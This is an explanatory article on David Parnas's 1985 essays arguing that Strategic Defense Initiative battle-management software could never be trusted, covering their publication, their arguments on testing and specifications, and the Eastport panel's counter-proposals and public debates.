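# David Parnas's 1985 essays on missile-defence software: their publication and reception

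## How did the essays come to be written and published?

*Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, by David Lorge Parnas, is a set of eight short essays about the software that a defence against nuclear missiles would need. Parnas, a software engineer, wrote them in June 1985 during a few weeks on a Pentagon advisory panel and submitted them with his resignation. He concluded that nobody could have good grounds, before an attack, to believe that the software would work. Newspapers reported the story in July. The magazine *American Scientist* printed the essays in full that autumn, and *Communications of the ACM*, the main journal of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), reprinted them in December.

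### The programme and its software

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called on scientists to find a means of "rendering these nuclear weapons impotent and obsolete". A new Pentagon office, the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO), ran the research programme that then began, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), popularly known as "Star Wars". By the summer of 1985 SDIO hoped to spend $33 billion over six years on research and testing, Mohr (1985) reported in *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*, the *New York Times* story that first made Parnas's resignation widely known. Congress had already cut $400 million from the previous year's request, and design work had only just begun.

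A long-range missile flies in three phases. In the boost phase, its rocket engines burn for a few minutes and give off so much heat that the missile is easy to see. In the midcourse phase, the warheads coast through space, perhaps among decoys. In the terminal phase, they fall back through the atmosphere towards their targets. The whole flight lasts about half an hour. SDI's planners wanted to be able to attack the missile or its warheads in every phase.

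The planners called the job of coordinating all this "battle management". According to Parnas, the software would have to warn of an attack quickly and reliably, work out where the attack came from and what its likely targets were, and calculate the missiles' trajectories. It would also have to tell warheads from decoys, assign targets to particular sensors and weapons, control each weapon in detail, and judge after every shot whether the target was destroyed.

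The Fletcher Report, a study of missile defence chaired by James Fletcher, a former head of NASA, gave the government its first detailed picture of battle management. Its Volume V set out a model for the computing, and military laboratories began to work from it. One of them, the Rome Air Development Center, estimated that the software would need 24.61 million lines of code. Jim Horning, a computer scientist, reported that figure in an online digest, the *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems* (1985), after spending a day with the advisory panel in August 1985, when Parnas had already left it. Horning found that the panel used the Fletcher Report only as a starting point for discussion. Other estimates were far higher. A *Science* news article of 19 April 1985, two months before Parnas resigned, put the requirement at up to 100 million lines of error-free code. *Star Wars*, a later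 chapter on the professional responsibility of computer scientists, opens with that passage.

### Parnas and the panel

Parnas was an unlikely person to embarrass the Pentagon. Among programmers he was best known for information hiding, a principle for dividing a large program into modules. Each module hides a design decision, so that people working on other modules need not know about it or change their own work when it changes. Cunningham's *Revealing the Secrets of David Parnas* emphasizes how human this idea is, since Parnas thinks of a module as a work assignment for one or more programmers, while most people would think of it as a piece of code.

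He had also worked for the US Navy for more than a decade. This work began in 1971, when the Navy asked him to review a new computer design. In the interview *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (1987), Parnas recalled that he thought the design "incredibly inept" and joined scientists at the Naval Research Laboratory in a campaign of several years to kill it. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists him as a consultant to the laboratory from 1972 and as half-time head of its software engineering research section from 1979 to 1982.

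When Parnas wrote about the difficulty of weapons software, he was drawing partly on his largest Navy job. In 1977 the laboratory and the Naval Weapons Center at China Lake, California, asked him to show that academic methods, including his own, could work on a real military program. He was to build a second version of an existing real-time program (one that must deliver its results by fixed deadlines) so that the Navy could compare the two. The program handled navigation and weapon delivery for the A-7 attack aircraft, and its requirements document alone ran to 523 pages. The Navy expected the project to take two to four years. It was still going on eight years later, although the system was much smaller than SDI's and a working version already existed.

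In May 1985 the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO) invited Parnas to join its Panel on Computing in Support of Battle Management, at $1,000 a day. According to his *SDI* (1988), the panel was to recommend a research and development programme on the computing problems of space-based defence. The *New York Times* reported that the panel had nine members, while the *Los Angeles Times*, in *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel*, reported ten. In a German article, *Warum ich an SDI nicht mitarbeite* ("Why I am not working on SDI", 1987), Parnas writes that he heard at the time that the missile-defence programme was a way out of the arms race.

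### The resignation

Parnas's letter of appointment was dated 5 June. He went to the panel's first meeting, spent about two weeks writing position papers on the problems he saw, and resigned on 28 June. He later explained that he wrote the papers to organise his own thoughts. His explanation is some evidence against the suspicion that he joined the panel in order to resign, though it is his own testimony.

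The letter survives in the Reagan Library's *CHRON September 1985 (3)*, a folder from the papers of Jack Matlock, who worked on Soviet affairs for the National Security Council. Parnas addressed it to James Offutt, the SDIO official in charge of battle management, and sent copies to the rest of the panel. "I cannot, in good conscience, accept further payment for useless effort," he wrote. He argued that the kind of system SDIO was considering could not meet SDIO's stated goals, and that SDIO was the wrong body to fund and manage the research, so most of the money would be wasted. He added that the panel was badly constituted, unclear about its task and short of information.

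The next part of the letter is sharper than anything in the essays' technical sections. Parnas predicted that SDIO would easily find software experts to contradict him, and he explained why their opinion should count for less. Some would want the funding. At the panel's first sittings, he wrote, "I could see the dollar figures dazzling everyone involved." Others would enjoy the puzzles, whether or not the work produced anything useful. He admitted to liking both money and technical challenges himself. This accusation about motives can't settle whether the software was feasible, but it helps explain why the quarrel became personal so quickly, since his former colleagues on the panel were among the people it described.

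Parnas told Offutt that his conclusions rested on more than twenty years of software engineering research, including more than eight on real-time software for military aircraft, and not on political or policy judgments. Unlike many other academic critics of SDI, he said, he had not objected in the past to defence work or to research with defence money. He was willing to stake his professional reputation on his conclusions. He repeated this passage almost word for word in the published introduction, where he also said that he had avoided political issues in the essays because he had nothing to add to what others had said.

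His record supports the claim about the past, but the word "unpolitical" is harder to apply to everything that came after. In the 1987 interview he said he wanted no more contracts with the US military, which he no longer considered a force for security in the world, and that SDI had opened the eyes "of even the voluntarily blind like myself". He had expected to lose all his military contracts when he spoke out and was surprised to keep them. His politics seem to have changed during the dispute, or at least he became readier to talk about them. Either way, the 1987 remarks are poor evidence of what drove him in June 1985.

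### From the White House to the newspapers

Parnas wanted the President to hear his argument and did not rely on SDIO to pass it on. On 2 July he sent the letter and all eight papers to George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser. He explained in a note that he had tried to remove the technical jargon so that scientists outside computing could follow the papers.

On 20 September Matlock attached the papers to a confidential memorandum for John Poindexter, then the deputy national security adviser. Poindexter was to meet Tom Johnson, an Army officer who ran a science laboratory at West Point and advised SDI in several capacities, for a candid talk about which parts of the programme were technically viable. "I know you have a particular interest in the software aspects," Matlock wrote, and he promised that Johnson would be ready to discuss Parnas's papers too. He asked Poindexter to hold the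 meeting "very close". Keyworth's covering letter is with the papers, so this copy probably came through the science adviser's office. The memorandum is good evidence that people near the top of the White House staff took the software question seriously, but not that any of them agreed with Parnas.

The folder's index lists the letter and each of the eight essays under the code for classified national security information, with a release date of June 2007, although the essays had been in libraries for more than twenty years by then.

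The story became public on 12 July 1985 with Mohr's article in the *New York Times*. Mohr had interviewed Parnas and Offutt that week, and he quoted from the letter and from what he described as 17 pages of accompanying memorandums. Parnas told him that even a finished system would be useless, because "we wouldn't trust the system if we did build it". Offutt replied that the purpose of the research was to find better methods. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, Parnas was the first scientist known to have quit after SDIO had hired him. Other well-known scientists, including the Nobel laureate Hans Bethe, already opposed SDI, but from outside the programme.

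On 26 July *Science* wrote that the resignation had "brought to light a controversy within the computer science community", a line that the draft *Statement on SDI* (1985) repeats. Readers of electronic mailing lists soon disputed a remark in a *Boston Globe* story that a realistic test of the system "would require a practice nuclear war".

Press accounts were a poor basis for a technical argument, as Parnas found within weeks. In mid-August John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, criticised the computer scientists who called SDI's programs impossible to write and verify. Parnas answered that McCarthy was attacking a paper he had not read. He wrote that he had made a weaker claim, that nobody could know with confidence that such a program met its specification or that the specification was the right one.

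### The journals and the ACM's risk forum

Parnas seems to have turned the papers into a University of Victoria report almost at once. The *Curriculum Vitae* describes the published article as a revision of that report, which was number 47 in a series whose number 48 dates from July 1985. At the end of August, the RISKS Forum announced that the eight papers, already widely discussed, would appear in the September *American Scientist*.

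*American Scientist* published the essays in its September–October issue (volume 73, number 5, pages 432 to 440). It is the magazine of Sigma Xi, a scientific research society, and its readers come from every science. The editors explained that excerpts had run widely in the press and that they thought it useful to publish the essays "in their entirety to stimulate scientific discussion of the feasibility of the project".

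Three ACM publications also printed them.

- Parnas's *Software aspects of strategic defense systems* (1985) took up pages 15 to 23 of the October issue of *Software Engineering Notes*, the newsletter of the ACM's special interest group on software engineering.
- *Communications of the ACM* followed in December, on pages 1326 to 1335. The ACM's own record of the reprint credits *American Scientist*.
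- *Computers and Society*, the newsletter of the ACM group concerned with computing's social effects, ran *The Parnas papers* (Parnas, 1985) on pages 27 to 37.

Library catalogues date the last of these to January 1985, five months before Parnas began writing the essays. January is probably a placeholder, since the same catalogue entry lists volumes "14,15" and issues "1,2,3,4", apparently because one combined issue replaced a long run of separate ones. The issue cannot have come out before the end of June 1985, but the exact month is uncertain.

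The editors of *Communications* had a different reason from those of *American Scientist*. They reprinted the essays as part of the ACM's new Forum on Risks to the Public in the use of computer systems, and "Computer Risks Forum" runs across the top of the pages. Worry about society's dependence on computers had been growing for some years. Kennedy (2025), in *The Boundaries of Responsibility*, traces it through two official studies of 1981, one American and one from the OECD, to a public statement by computer scientists in 1984. In February 1985 the ACM's president, Adele Goldberg, published a letter in *Communications* about an "increasingly critical dependence on the use of computers", and MetaFilter's *Complex Systems Break in Complex Ways* (2015) presents the forum as the response to it. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, started an electronic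 mailing list, RISKS, on 1 August 1985. According to SRI International's *Risks Forum*, the list was one outlet for Neumann's forum, which also supplied material to *Software Engineering Notes* and, later, to a regular column in *Communications*.

According to the index to the RISKS Forum's first volume (1986), the opening issue had an item headed "David Parnas and SDI", alongside an ACM Council resolution of October 1984 and a paper on missile-defence software by Herbert Lin of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The essays suited the forum's rules as well as its subject. Contributors had to avoid "overt political statements", and although Parnas had written about a weapons programme at the centre of national politics, seven of his eight essays dealt only with whether the software could be trusted. Neither journal's editors endorsed his conclusions; those at *American Scientist* wanted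 a discussion, and *Communications* had a forum for such questions.

Translations into Dutch, German, Japanese, Hebrew and Swedish appeared within about a year of the reprint. The printed text differed only slightly from the June typescript that Offutt had received. The typescript's reference to a "30 minute war" was replaced by a range of times. A complaint that programming practice had hardly changed, "especially for real-time systems", was changed to refer to military systems. The typescript ends with a request for a thorough review of how the Defense Department manages research, and the printed version adds that people from outside the department should carry it out.

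## What do the eight essays argue?

Parnas says the essays can be read in any order, which may be why he never states his main argument in full in one place. The argument has four premises, which are spread across the first four essays.

1. A program has an enormous number of possible states and little repeating structure, so engineers can neither test every case nor use the mathematics that lets them trust a bridge.
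2. Large programs become reliable only when people test them under realistic conditions and repair them in use.
3. SDI's software could have neither. Its designers also could not know in advance what targets it would face, how much work it would have to do, or which of its computers would survive.
4. Good design methods depend on experience with similar systems, and nobody had built one.

Parnas concludes from these that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded". The fifth, sixth and seventh essays reject possible ways round the problem, and the eighth is about research money.

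### Too many states to test

In the first essay, Parnas tries to explain why software fails much more often than other engineered products, even when very good programmers write it. His explanation is based on the number of states a system can be in, where a state is the full set of values the system holds at one moment.

A bridge behaves continuously, meaning that a small change in load causes only a small change in how far it bends. An engineer who has tested a beam at ten and twelve tonnes therefore knows roughly what it will do at eleven. This kind of estimate is unreliable for digital systems, because one changed bit can send a program down a different path. Computer circuits are also digital and have huge numbers of states, but manufacturers build them from many copies of a few small parts and can test each kind of part exhaustively. Programs seldom have that kind of repetition.

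Suppose a program's behaviour depends on 100 independent yes/no conditions. These can combine in 2<sup>100</sup> ways, or about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>. A machine that tried a billion combinations every second would need some 40 trillion years to try them all, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe. Testers can group similar cases, but they have to guess which cases are similar, and they may guess wrong.

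Parnas knew of two remedies and thought both helped. Programmers can divide software into small, well-organised pieces, and they can use mathematical logic where the mathematics of continuous functions fails. But surprises come from the interactions between the pieces, and in 1985 a program's logical description was often harder to understand than the program itself.

The third essay explains how mistakes get into software. A teacher once told Parnas that he taught programming by telling students to "Think like a computer" and write down each thing the machine must do, in order. This works for a short program. Once there are branches and loops, the programmer has to remember every way of reaching each point and what each stored value means there, and eventually forgets something. With several computers running at once, there is no single sequence of steps to follow. Only extensive testing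 can begin to find the mistakes, and it can still miss a rare ordering of events like the one that had stopped a space shuttle launch a few years before.

All of this is also true of the software in banks and airliners, much of which people have good reason to trust. The number of states is therefore not enough to establish Parnas's conclusion. He also has to explain how ordinary software becomes trustworthy and why SDI's software could not become so in the same way.

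### No rehearsal and no repairs

Parnas argues that people come to trust ordinary software because its failures happen where they can fix them. Managers release a program when the rate of new errors is acceptably low, without anyone knowing that it is correct. Even a minor change to a military aircraft's software goes through extensive ground tests, then flight tests that come close to battle conditions, yet bugs still show up in combat. Helicopters carried programmers to Navy ships to deal with them, and debugging notes covered the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam. "It is only through such modifications that software becomes reliable," he wrote.

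SDI's software would get its first realistic test in a nuclear war lasting 30 to 90 minutes. There would be little chance for a person to step in, and none to find a bug and correct it. The builders could of course run simulated attacks. But they would have to write the simulation from their own assumptions about the enemy, so the same wrong assumption could sit in both the program and the test. (The panel that Parnas had left would reply that a different architecture could make the system testable.)

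Nobody can write software to aim weapons without these assumptions. Designers use what they know about enemy missiles to decide how the program will recognise a target, how often it will sample the sensors and how it will filter out noise. An enemy could change some of those characteristics on the day of battle. Years later, the same weakness appeared in a dispute over software that the contractor TRW had written to tell warheads from decoys. Bowyer (2002), in *"Star Wars" Revisited*, recounts that a review team found the programs "well designed", provided that the Pentagon had the right information about the enemy's warheads and decoys.

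Parnas also argued that nobody could say with confidence what the heaviest workload for missile-defence software would be. A program that must meet fixed deadlines usually contains a schedule, worked out beforehand, for its heaviest workload.

Nor could anyone say what equipment would be left to run the program, since the enemy would probably attack the computers and the links between them. Engineers do know how to build software that carries on when parts of a system fail. Parnas had seen them succeed only under four conditions:

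- They could predict the likely failures from past experience.
- The failures were rare and statistically independent of one another.
- The system had capacity to spare.
- The system could miss a deadline without lasting harm.

Parnas thought that battle management met none of these conditions. His argument rests on his own experience as an engineer and is not a proof, but the conditions are specific enough that a critic could offer a counterexample.

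Bowyer, who built a university teaching module around the dispute, thinks that unknown specifications almost settle it by themselves. A specification states what a program must do, and if you can't know that, you can't know that you have written the right program. This reasoning seems incomplete, because a fighter aircraft's software also faces an intelligent enemy, yet air forces come to trust it as the aircraft flies many missions and programmers correct the software after failures. The argument against SDI needs both the unknown enemy and the fact that the system would be used only once.

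### The Navy project

In the fourth essay, Parnas explains why he did not expect better design methods to make up for some of the missing tests, although he had invented some of those methods himself. His evidence is the Navy project on the A-7 attack aircraft, by then known as Software Cost Reduction.

The project team had to write complete requirements before designing anything. It had to divide the program into modules by information hiding and specify each module precisely before anyone wrote its code. The finished program would be a set of cooperating processes, each with its own timing and deadline.

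Although the A-7 program was still unfinished, Parnas concluded that much of what academics recommended could work on a real weapon system. But the methods were hard to apply, and they reduced errors and the need for testing without eliminating either. His most important finding for SDI was that success with these methods depends on experience building and maintaining similar systems, which was plentiful for the A-7 but did not exist for SDI battle management.

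One late project is weak evidence for a general rule about experience. Software Cost Reduction was also meant to produce model documents for other teams to copy, which may explain part of the delay. The project is more convincing as a comparison with SDI. Parnas, one of the best-known designers in the field, had a known aircraft, a working program to study and a far smaller system to build, and he had not finished in eight years. He wrote that he could not do the SDI job even if someone gave it to him with all the resources he wanted, and "I don't expect the next 20 years of research to change that fact."

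### Errors, impossibility and trust

Parnas conflates three claims about the software: that it will contain errors, that nobody can build it, and that nobody can know that it works. His premises support some of these claims much better than others.

The software would almost certainly contain errors, but this is the least damaging objection to the defence system. Every large program has errors, many of them harmless, and a system with bugs might still destroy most of the warheads.

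In his introduction, Parnas writes that systems of the sort SDIO was considering "cannot be built", and he promises to describe the properties that make the software "unattainable". His premises don't establish that building it is impossible. A team with enough skill and luck might write a program that would work in an attack, even though a shortage of tests, information about the enemy and past experience would leave the team without evidence that it had succeeded.

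The premises do support the claim about trust, and "cannot be built" follows from that claim if confidence is itself a requirement. According to the second essay, Reagan's goal required software in which people could have "extremely high confidence". A system that nobody can trust would not meet that requirement, however well it might have performed. This is probably what Parnas meant, and it is close to the narrower claim he defended against John McCarthy that August. But the conclusion depends on Reagan's goal. A government that wanted only to make an attack less certain of success could settle for less confidence.

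The words "any confidence" also go a little too far. Tests of single parts and simulated attacks would give some grounds for confidence, though not enough. In a 1985 debate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as Bowyer recounts, Parnas suggested a more practical standard, the confidence you have that your car will start when you turn the key. The argument looks strong by that standard, because people trust the key after turning it many times.

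Parnas said in the same debate that his argument did not depend on the size of the program, so the dispute over how many million lines of code SDI needed was irrelevant to it. In the second essay, he treats size as something that makes every other difficulty worse.

Parnas's argument weakens as the attack gets smaller. Bowyer noticed an inconsistency that a class discussing the debate has to resolve. People who accept "in principle" the argument against a defence facing tens of thousands of warheads often feel that a defence against a handful of missiles might be possible. Bowyer explains that engineers could give the smaller system a great deal of spare capacity, which is one of Parnas's four conditions for software that survives failures. The argument is therefore less absolute than "in principle" suggests, although a small attack can still include decoys that nobody has seen before.

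### Three ways out that Parnas rejected

The fifth essay deals with artificial intelligence, a term that Parnas thought people were using for two different things. AI-1 is the use of computers to solve problems that previously only human intelligence could solve. AI-2 is a set of techniques in which programmers ask human experts for their rules of thumb and write those rules into a program. A program can meet one definition without meeting the other. For example, a speech recogniser built on probability theory would count as AI-1 but not AI-2.

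Parnas admired some of the work in AI-1, but it solved separate problems, and he could find no common technique in it to apply to missile defence. He also noted that what counts as AI-1 changes over time, because people stop calling a task intelligent once they understand how a machine does it, as had happened long before with arithmetic.

Parnas thought AI-2, which builds programs from experts' rules, was dangerous. He argued that these rules are inconsistent, incomplete and often wrong, and that programmers patch them by adding a rule whenever a case fails, until nobody can predict what the program will do. For missile defence, there might also be no experts to ask. Parnas doubted that anyone could look at objects in ballistic flight and reliably tell warheads from decoys.

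The sixth essay is about automatic programming, the idea that a person would only have to write down what a program should do and the computer would produce the program. Parnas had heard this idea throughout his career. In the 1940s the term meant a machine that punched the right holes in a paper tape when the programmer typed a short code. Later it meant translation from languages such as Fortran. Each time, he argued, it was a flattering name for programming in a higher-level language than was previously available.

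He argued that if the description spells out a procedure, writing it is already programming, and little has changed. If it gives only the desired result, he expected the computer to produce a program too slow for a system with hard deadlines. People make mistakes in both kinds of description, and for SDI nobody had the information to write a trustworthy one.

In the seventh essay, Parnas was more respectful of program verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. He agreed that programs are mathematical objects and that it makes sense to prove things about them. But the proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines that did neatly defined mathematical tasks. He knew of no way to prove that a program would behave correctly when its hardware failed in unknown ways and its input contained errors. A proof can also show only that a program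 meets its specification, so he questioned what anyone would learn from one if nobody could write the right specification for SDI.

Research has since overtaken most of these forecasts, but the objection about specifications still stands. Parnas's prediction covered twenty years, and after they had passed the blog Wordyard (2007) judged it correct. AI systems now write a great deal of working code from plain descriptions. *Verified but Vacuous*, by Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), reports that the best models solve 70 to 95 per cent of one standard type of short exercise. Proofs also now extend far beyond 500-line programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's AI model, Claude, proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent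 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Although it proves a theorem and doesn't verify a weapons program, it shows how long a checked proof can now be. Even so, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists first that experts had carefully vetted the statement itself. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows why this matters with a plausible Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false because it allows the numbers to be zero. Software has a similar problem. Vempaty and colleagues found that, among programs whose machine-checked proofs referred to a written specification, 11 per cent in one set of tasks and 15 per cent in another still failed tests that the AI had not seen. Experts can usually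 settle what a theorem should state, but in missile defence the enemy decides part of what the specification should contain, and a longer proof does not supply that information.

### Research money and the panel

In the eighth essay, Parnas responds to people he had talked to who agreed that the software could not be built but still wanted the programme to continue because it would pay for good research. He asks whether it is honest to take money that the public is spending in the hope of a defence, but says he is no expert on moral questions and does not pursue the question further.

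Parnas's main objection is that the money would buy little good research. In many years of work with the Defense Department, he had seen it spend a great deal on useless projects. He thought SDIO was too busy promoting its programme to judge the quality of the work it paid for. Any good research from SDI would have uses far beyond missile defence, so in his view teams of scientists should manage it as part of a broader effort. He also quoted a professor at the Technion, an Israeli university, who had compared overfunded research to heroin. Almost all the evidence here is Parnas's own experience, so a reader who had seen the same department fund better projects would have no particular reason to agree with him.

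Parnas then wrote that all the panel's members stood to profit if the programme continued. He added that none had built real battle-management software, and that the panel had no experts on calculating trajectories or on pattern recognition. The complaint about expertise is more relevant to the technical argument than the complaint about profit, because Parnas held that good design depends on experience with similar systems.

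## How did the panel Parnas left answer him?

The rest of the panel continued without Parnas, meeting for 17 days in the summer of 1985. In December its members reported to the director of SDIO under the name Eastport Study Group. They accepted most of what Parnas had written about software, but thought a different system architecture could avoid the problems he described. In their view, SDIO's contractors had copied a design that nobody could program or test, and a looser design would make the job possible.

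### What the panel conceded

The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* lists eight members. Parnas brings the total to nine, the number the *New York Times* had counted. Danny Cohen of the University of Southern California was the chairman, and Charles Seitz of the California Institute of Technology combined the members' separate chapters into one report. Richard Lipton of Princeton and Alan Smith of Berkeley were also academic computer scientists. The other four came from the Navy's research office, private companies and the retired ranks of the Air Force. The members thanked Parnas by name in their introduction.

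The panel's main finding was that the computers and battle-management software were within reach of technologies "that could be developed within the next several years". In the next sentence, it called battle management the "paramount" problem of strategic defence. In its covering memorandum of February 1986, SDIO quoted both sentences and agreed that battle management could be the "long pole in the tent", the task that delays all the others. The press seems to have obtained the findings before then. Neumann's (1986) index in *Summary of RISKS Volume 1* has a 19 January entry on the "unreleased" report, with the headline "Specialists Fault 'Star Wars' Work".

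The panel agreed with much of what Parnas had said. Its members wrote that the software would contain errors simply because it would be so large, and they expected no breakthrough that would let anyone write "10 million lines of error-free code". They told SDIO not to look for a "magic bullet". The techniques they thought insufficient by themselves included all three that Parnas had rejected: artificial intelligence, automatic programming and program verification. They accepted that only a war could test the system at full scale. They found it troubling that many of the Defense Department's biggest software contractors were decades behind the state of the art.

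The panel's harshest criticism was of the designs that SDIO had paid for. Contractors had produced ten architecture studies earlier in 1985. Those that the panel reviewed followed the Fletcher Report's model closely, although the report included a warning that it was not a design manual. The contractors had planned the sensors and weapons first and treated battle management as something to add later, at less than five per cent of the total cost. The panel judged that most of the proposed architectures, including the Fletcher model, were not feasible because they required excessively sophisticated software and could not be tested adequately.

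The panel's estimate of "within the next several years" was an informed guess. Its members conceded that people can predict fairly accurately whether a software design is feasible only if they have already implemented a very similar one, which is close to what Parnas had concluded from the Navy project. Nobody had built a missile defence of this kind, so this limit applied to the panel as much as to the contractors. The panel therefore asked SDIO to pay for several prototypes, each starting at about 25 person-years of work, and warned that even these would give only approximate answers about a much larger system.

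### A looser design

In the Fletcher model, every sensor and weapon has all the information that might be relevant to its job, including a file that tracks every object in flight. A magazine article of September 1985 described such a defence as "a single organism" coordinating perhaps millions of actions to the millisecond. The panel saw no reason why a missile defence should work that way, since a commander-in-chief doesn't direct each soldier in an army.

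The panel proposed a decentralised architecture arranged as a hierarchy, like a military chain of command. At the bottom, sensors and weapons would process their own signals and do their own aiming. Satellites near one another would form a battle group, whose membership would change as they moved along their orbits. Computers higher up would combine the groups' reports, and the command authority at the top would decide whether the groups could fire.

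This can work because coordination over long distances can be slow. Missiles move slowly compared with radio signals, so a platform has no immediate use for information about events far beyond its reach. The panel gave the example of a battle group of satellites a few hundred kilometres apart, above a launching area. The satellites might share measurements every 10 milliseconds or so, since several views of a missile fix its position better than one. They would send only a summary up the hierarchy, where an update every second or so would be enough. No computer would need a complete and consistent record of the battle, because a defence can lose some details and carry on, unlike a bank, whose accounts are wrong if it loses even a small transaction.

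Looser coordination wastes shots, because two platforms that choose their own targets may both fire at one missile and leave another alone. The panel did a preliminary analysis and some simulations of the boost phase in which each platform chose its targets from its own sensor data. The platforms needed only about 20 per cent more shots than a perfectly coordinated defence to destroy the same number of missiles. Weapons and sensors would cost far more than software, so this is not a trivial expense. The panel still thought it worthwhile, because a designer who saved on weapons by writing cleverer software could end up with a system that did not work.

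The panel did not claim that the whole defence could be this loose. During the midcourse phase, some part of the system has to project where the warheads will come down and decide which to attack first, so that no single area's last defences face too many at once. The panel expected this to substantially reduce the number of warheads getting through, but admitted that it would be hard to test directly and that SDIO would have to rely on simulations. This part of the defence would therefore still have the weakness that the panel wanted the looser design to remove.

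### Testing the parts

The panel answered Parnas's argument about testing by comparing the defence with America's nuclear missiles, which nobody has tested all at once either. If a missile hits its target in 16 of 20 test flights, planners can assume a similar proportion of hits in a war, because one missile's malfunction does not generally cause another's. The panel applied the same reasoning to battle groups. Engineers would test each group separately, and if every group worked and none depended on the others, they could infer that the whole defence would work.

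The panel proposed simulating the battles that nobody could stage. It wanted several simulators, some able to run quickly through many battles and others detailed enough to run the real software, with "red teams" devising the attacks. After deployment, engineers would send simulated data to the sensors of satellites in orbit and see how the battle group responded, which the panel called in-line testing.

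These proposals answer part of Parnas's case, because the builders would get many chances to run the software and repair it before a war. But Parnas had also warned that a simulation and the program under test could share a wrong assumption about the enemy. The panel hoped to catch such mistakes by comparing several simulators and having independent groups check them. Yet in the same chapter it recommended that all the simulators use "the same abstractions and models", so that similar inputs would give similar results. Comparing such simulators can reveal programming errors, but if their common model of a Soviet decoy is wrong, they will all produce the same wrong result.

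The panel had a similar problem with diversity, relying in one chapter on an assumption that it treated as an open question in another. Different companies would supply different parts of the defence, and in the chapter on architecture the members wrote that an error in one company's system was unlikely to appear in another's. In the chapter on software they discussed a related technique, in which several teams write the same program and the computer compares the results. They asked for research into whether programmers' errors are "highly correlated", which would count against the technique.

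### The debate at MIT

Parnas and his former colleagues were arguing in public before the report came out. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), a group critical of SDI, sponsored a debate at MIT in the autumn of 1985. On 27 September the RISKS mailing list carried an announcement of an SDI debate, and on 19 November it carried an item about the MIT debate, so the debate probably took place between those dates. Jacky recalls in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* that he attended and that the *New York Times* was among the papers that covered it.

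Parnas and Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote *Computer Power and Human Reason*, argued that the software was not feasible. According to Bowyer in *Video Review*, Weizenbaum's points included the problem of unknown specifications. Seitz then outlined the hierarchical design. Cohen suggested that the size of the software might become "an asset rather than a liability", probably meaning that a defence with many separate parts can still work if it loses some of them. The moderator, Michael Dertouzos, had got a laugh by mentioning that planners wanted a "consistent distributed database" of missile tracks, since it is hard for a database to be both consistent and distributed. The panel's design was partly a way to avoid needing such a database.

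Cohen also pointed to the space shuttle as a system that depends on large, complex software. Parnas replied that NASA can delay a launch up to the last second, but the president can't call the Soviet Union to delay a nuclear war.

Bowyer, deliberately oversimplifying, summarises the debate as Parnas saying "We can't test it" and Seitz replying "We can build it", and concludes that Seitz did not refute Parnas. This seems right about Seitz's speech, which by Bowyer's account relied on the advantages of hierarchies and modules. It would be unfair to the panel's report, in which the members gave a whole chapter to simulation and testing and claimed outright that "it is possible to build a trustworthy strategic defense system". Their claim depends on whether the battle groups would be independent of one another, which was the main dispute at the next debate.

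### Independence and the Stanford debate

On 19 December 1985 Parnas and Lipton met at Stanford University, along with the physicist Richard Garwin and Major Simon Worden of SDIO. Dave Caulkins described the evening in the Arms-Discussion Digest (1985), an electronic mailing list. He belonged to CPSR, the critics' group behind the MIT debate, and warned readers that his impressions were incomplete and might be biased.

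Lipton, a former student of Parnas, agreed with many of his criticisms of the Fletcher design. But he went further than the panel and proposed having no battle-management system. Each platform would carry its own sensors, weapons and computers and would fight on its own, treating information from other platforms as advice. Engineers could test each platform separately and add new ones at any time. Different suppliers could write the software, and Lipton said the defence could even include a platform programmed by the KGB. He compared his scheme with the American banking system, which is made up of autonomous parts and works reasonably well although nobody has tested it as a whole.

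Parnas answered that the platforms would still form a system, whatever Lipton called it. He argued that missile defence was so difficult that it would need all available information, so the platforms would have to interact to share it. The panel had partly agreed with him on this, since its battle groups combined measurements from several sensors. Lipton replied that a platform might not need data from the others if it carried a powerful enough computer.

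Parnas then turned to the usual argument for a layered defence, with one layer for each phase of a missile's flight. The argument holds only if the layers fail independently. He said that nobody had proved this and that it was probably false.

The moderator, Marvin Goldberger, put the Soviet arsenal at about 9,000 strategic warheads. Suppose the Soviet Union launches them all, and each of three defensive layers would stop 90 per cent of them on its own. If the layers fail independently, 900 warheads get past the first layer, 90 past the second and 9 past the third. If the warheads that escape the first layer also escape the other two, all 900 arrive.

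Even a partial overlap in the layers' failures can let many more warheads through. If one warhead in a hundred, or 90 of the 9,000, carries a disguise that fools every layer, those 90 get through along with about 9 of the others. That is eleven times as many as would get through without the disguise.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault or event makes several supposedly independent parts fail together. Most engineers worry about accidental common causes, but a missile defence has an enemy looking for them. Garwin described a possible one at Stanford. The Soviet Union could fire old boosters as decoys and program its real missiles to stagger in flight so that they looked like the decoys. A hundred platforms with separately written software might all make the same mistake because they would all be watching the same deception. The panel's own design also had a shared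 part, a core of communication rules around which SDIO would build everything else.

Some tricks would work against only one layer. Light decoys separate from heavy warheads when they enter the atmosphere, so the terminal defences could tell them apart even if the midcourse defences had failed to. But the terminal phase may last as little as 40 seconds, and in that time the terminal defences would have to deal with everything the earlier layers had missed. One layer's failure can therefore overload the next even if the two share no fault. The comparison with nuclear missiles is weak here, because one missile's failure does not increase the load on the others.

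### What was the defence for?

Parnas also told the Stanford audience about a bank fraud in which someone had made a $38,000 cheque with one bank's name on it and another bank's magnetic code. The two banks' machines sent it back and forth until the thief had got away with the money. Lipton replied that the banking system as a whole had not collapsed. That is a good answer for banks, which can absorb such losses, but whether it holds for missile defence depends on how many warheads the defence may let through, and Parnas and the panel were assuming different goals.

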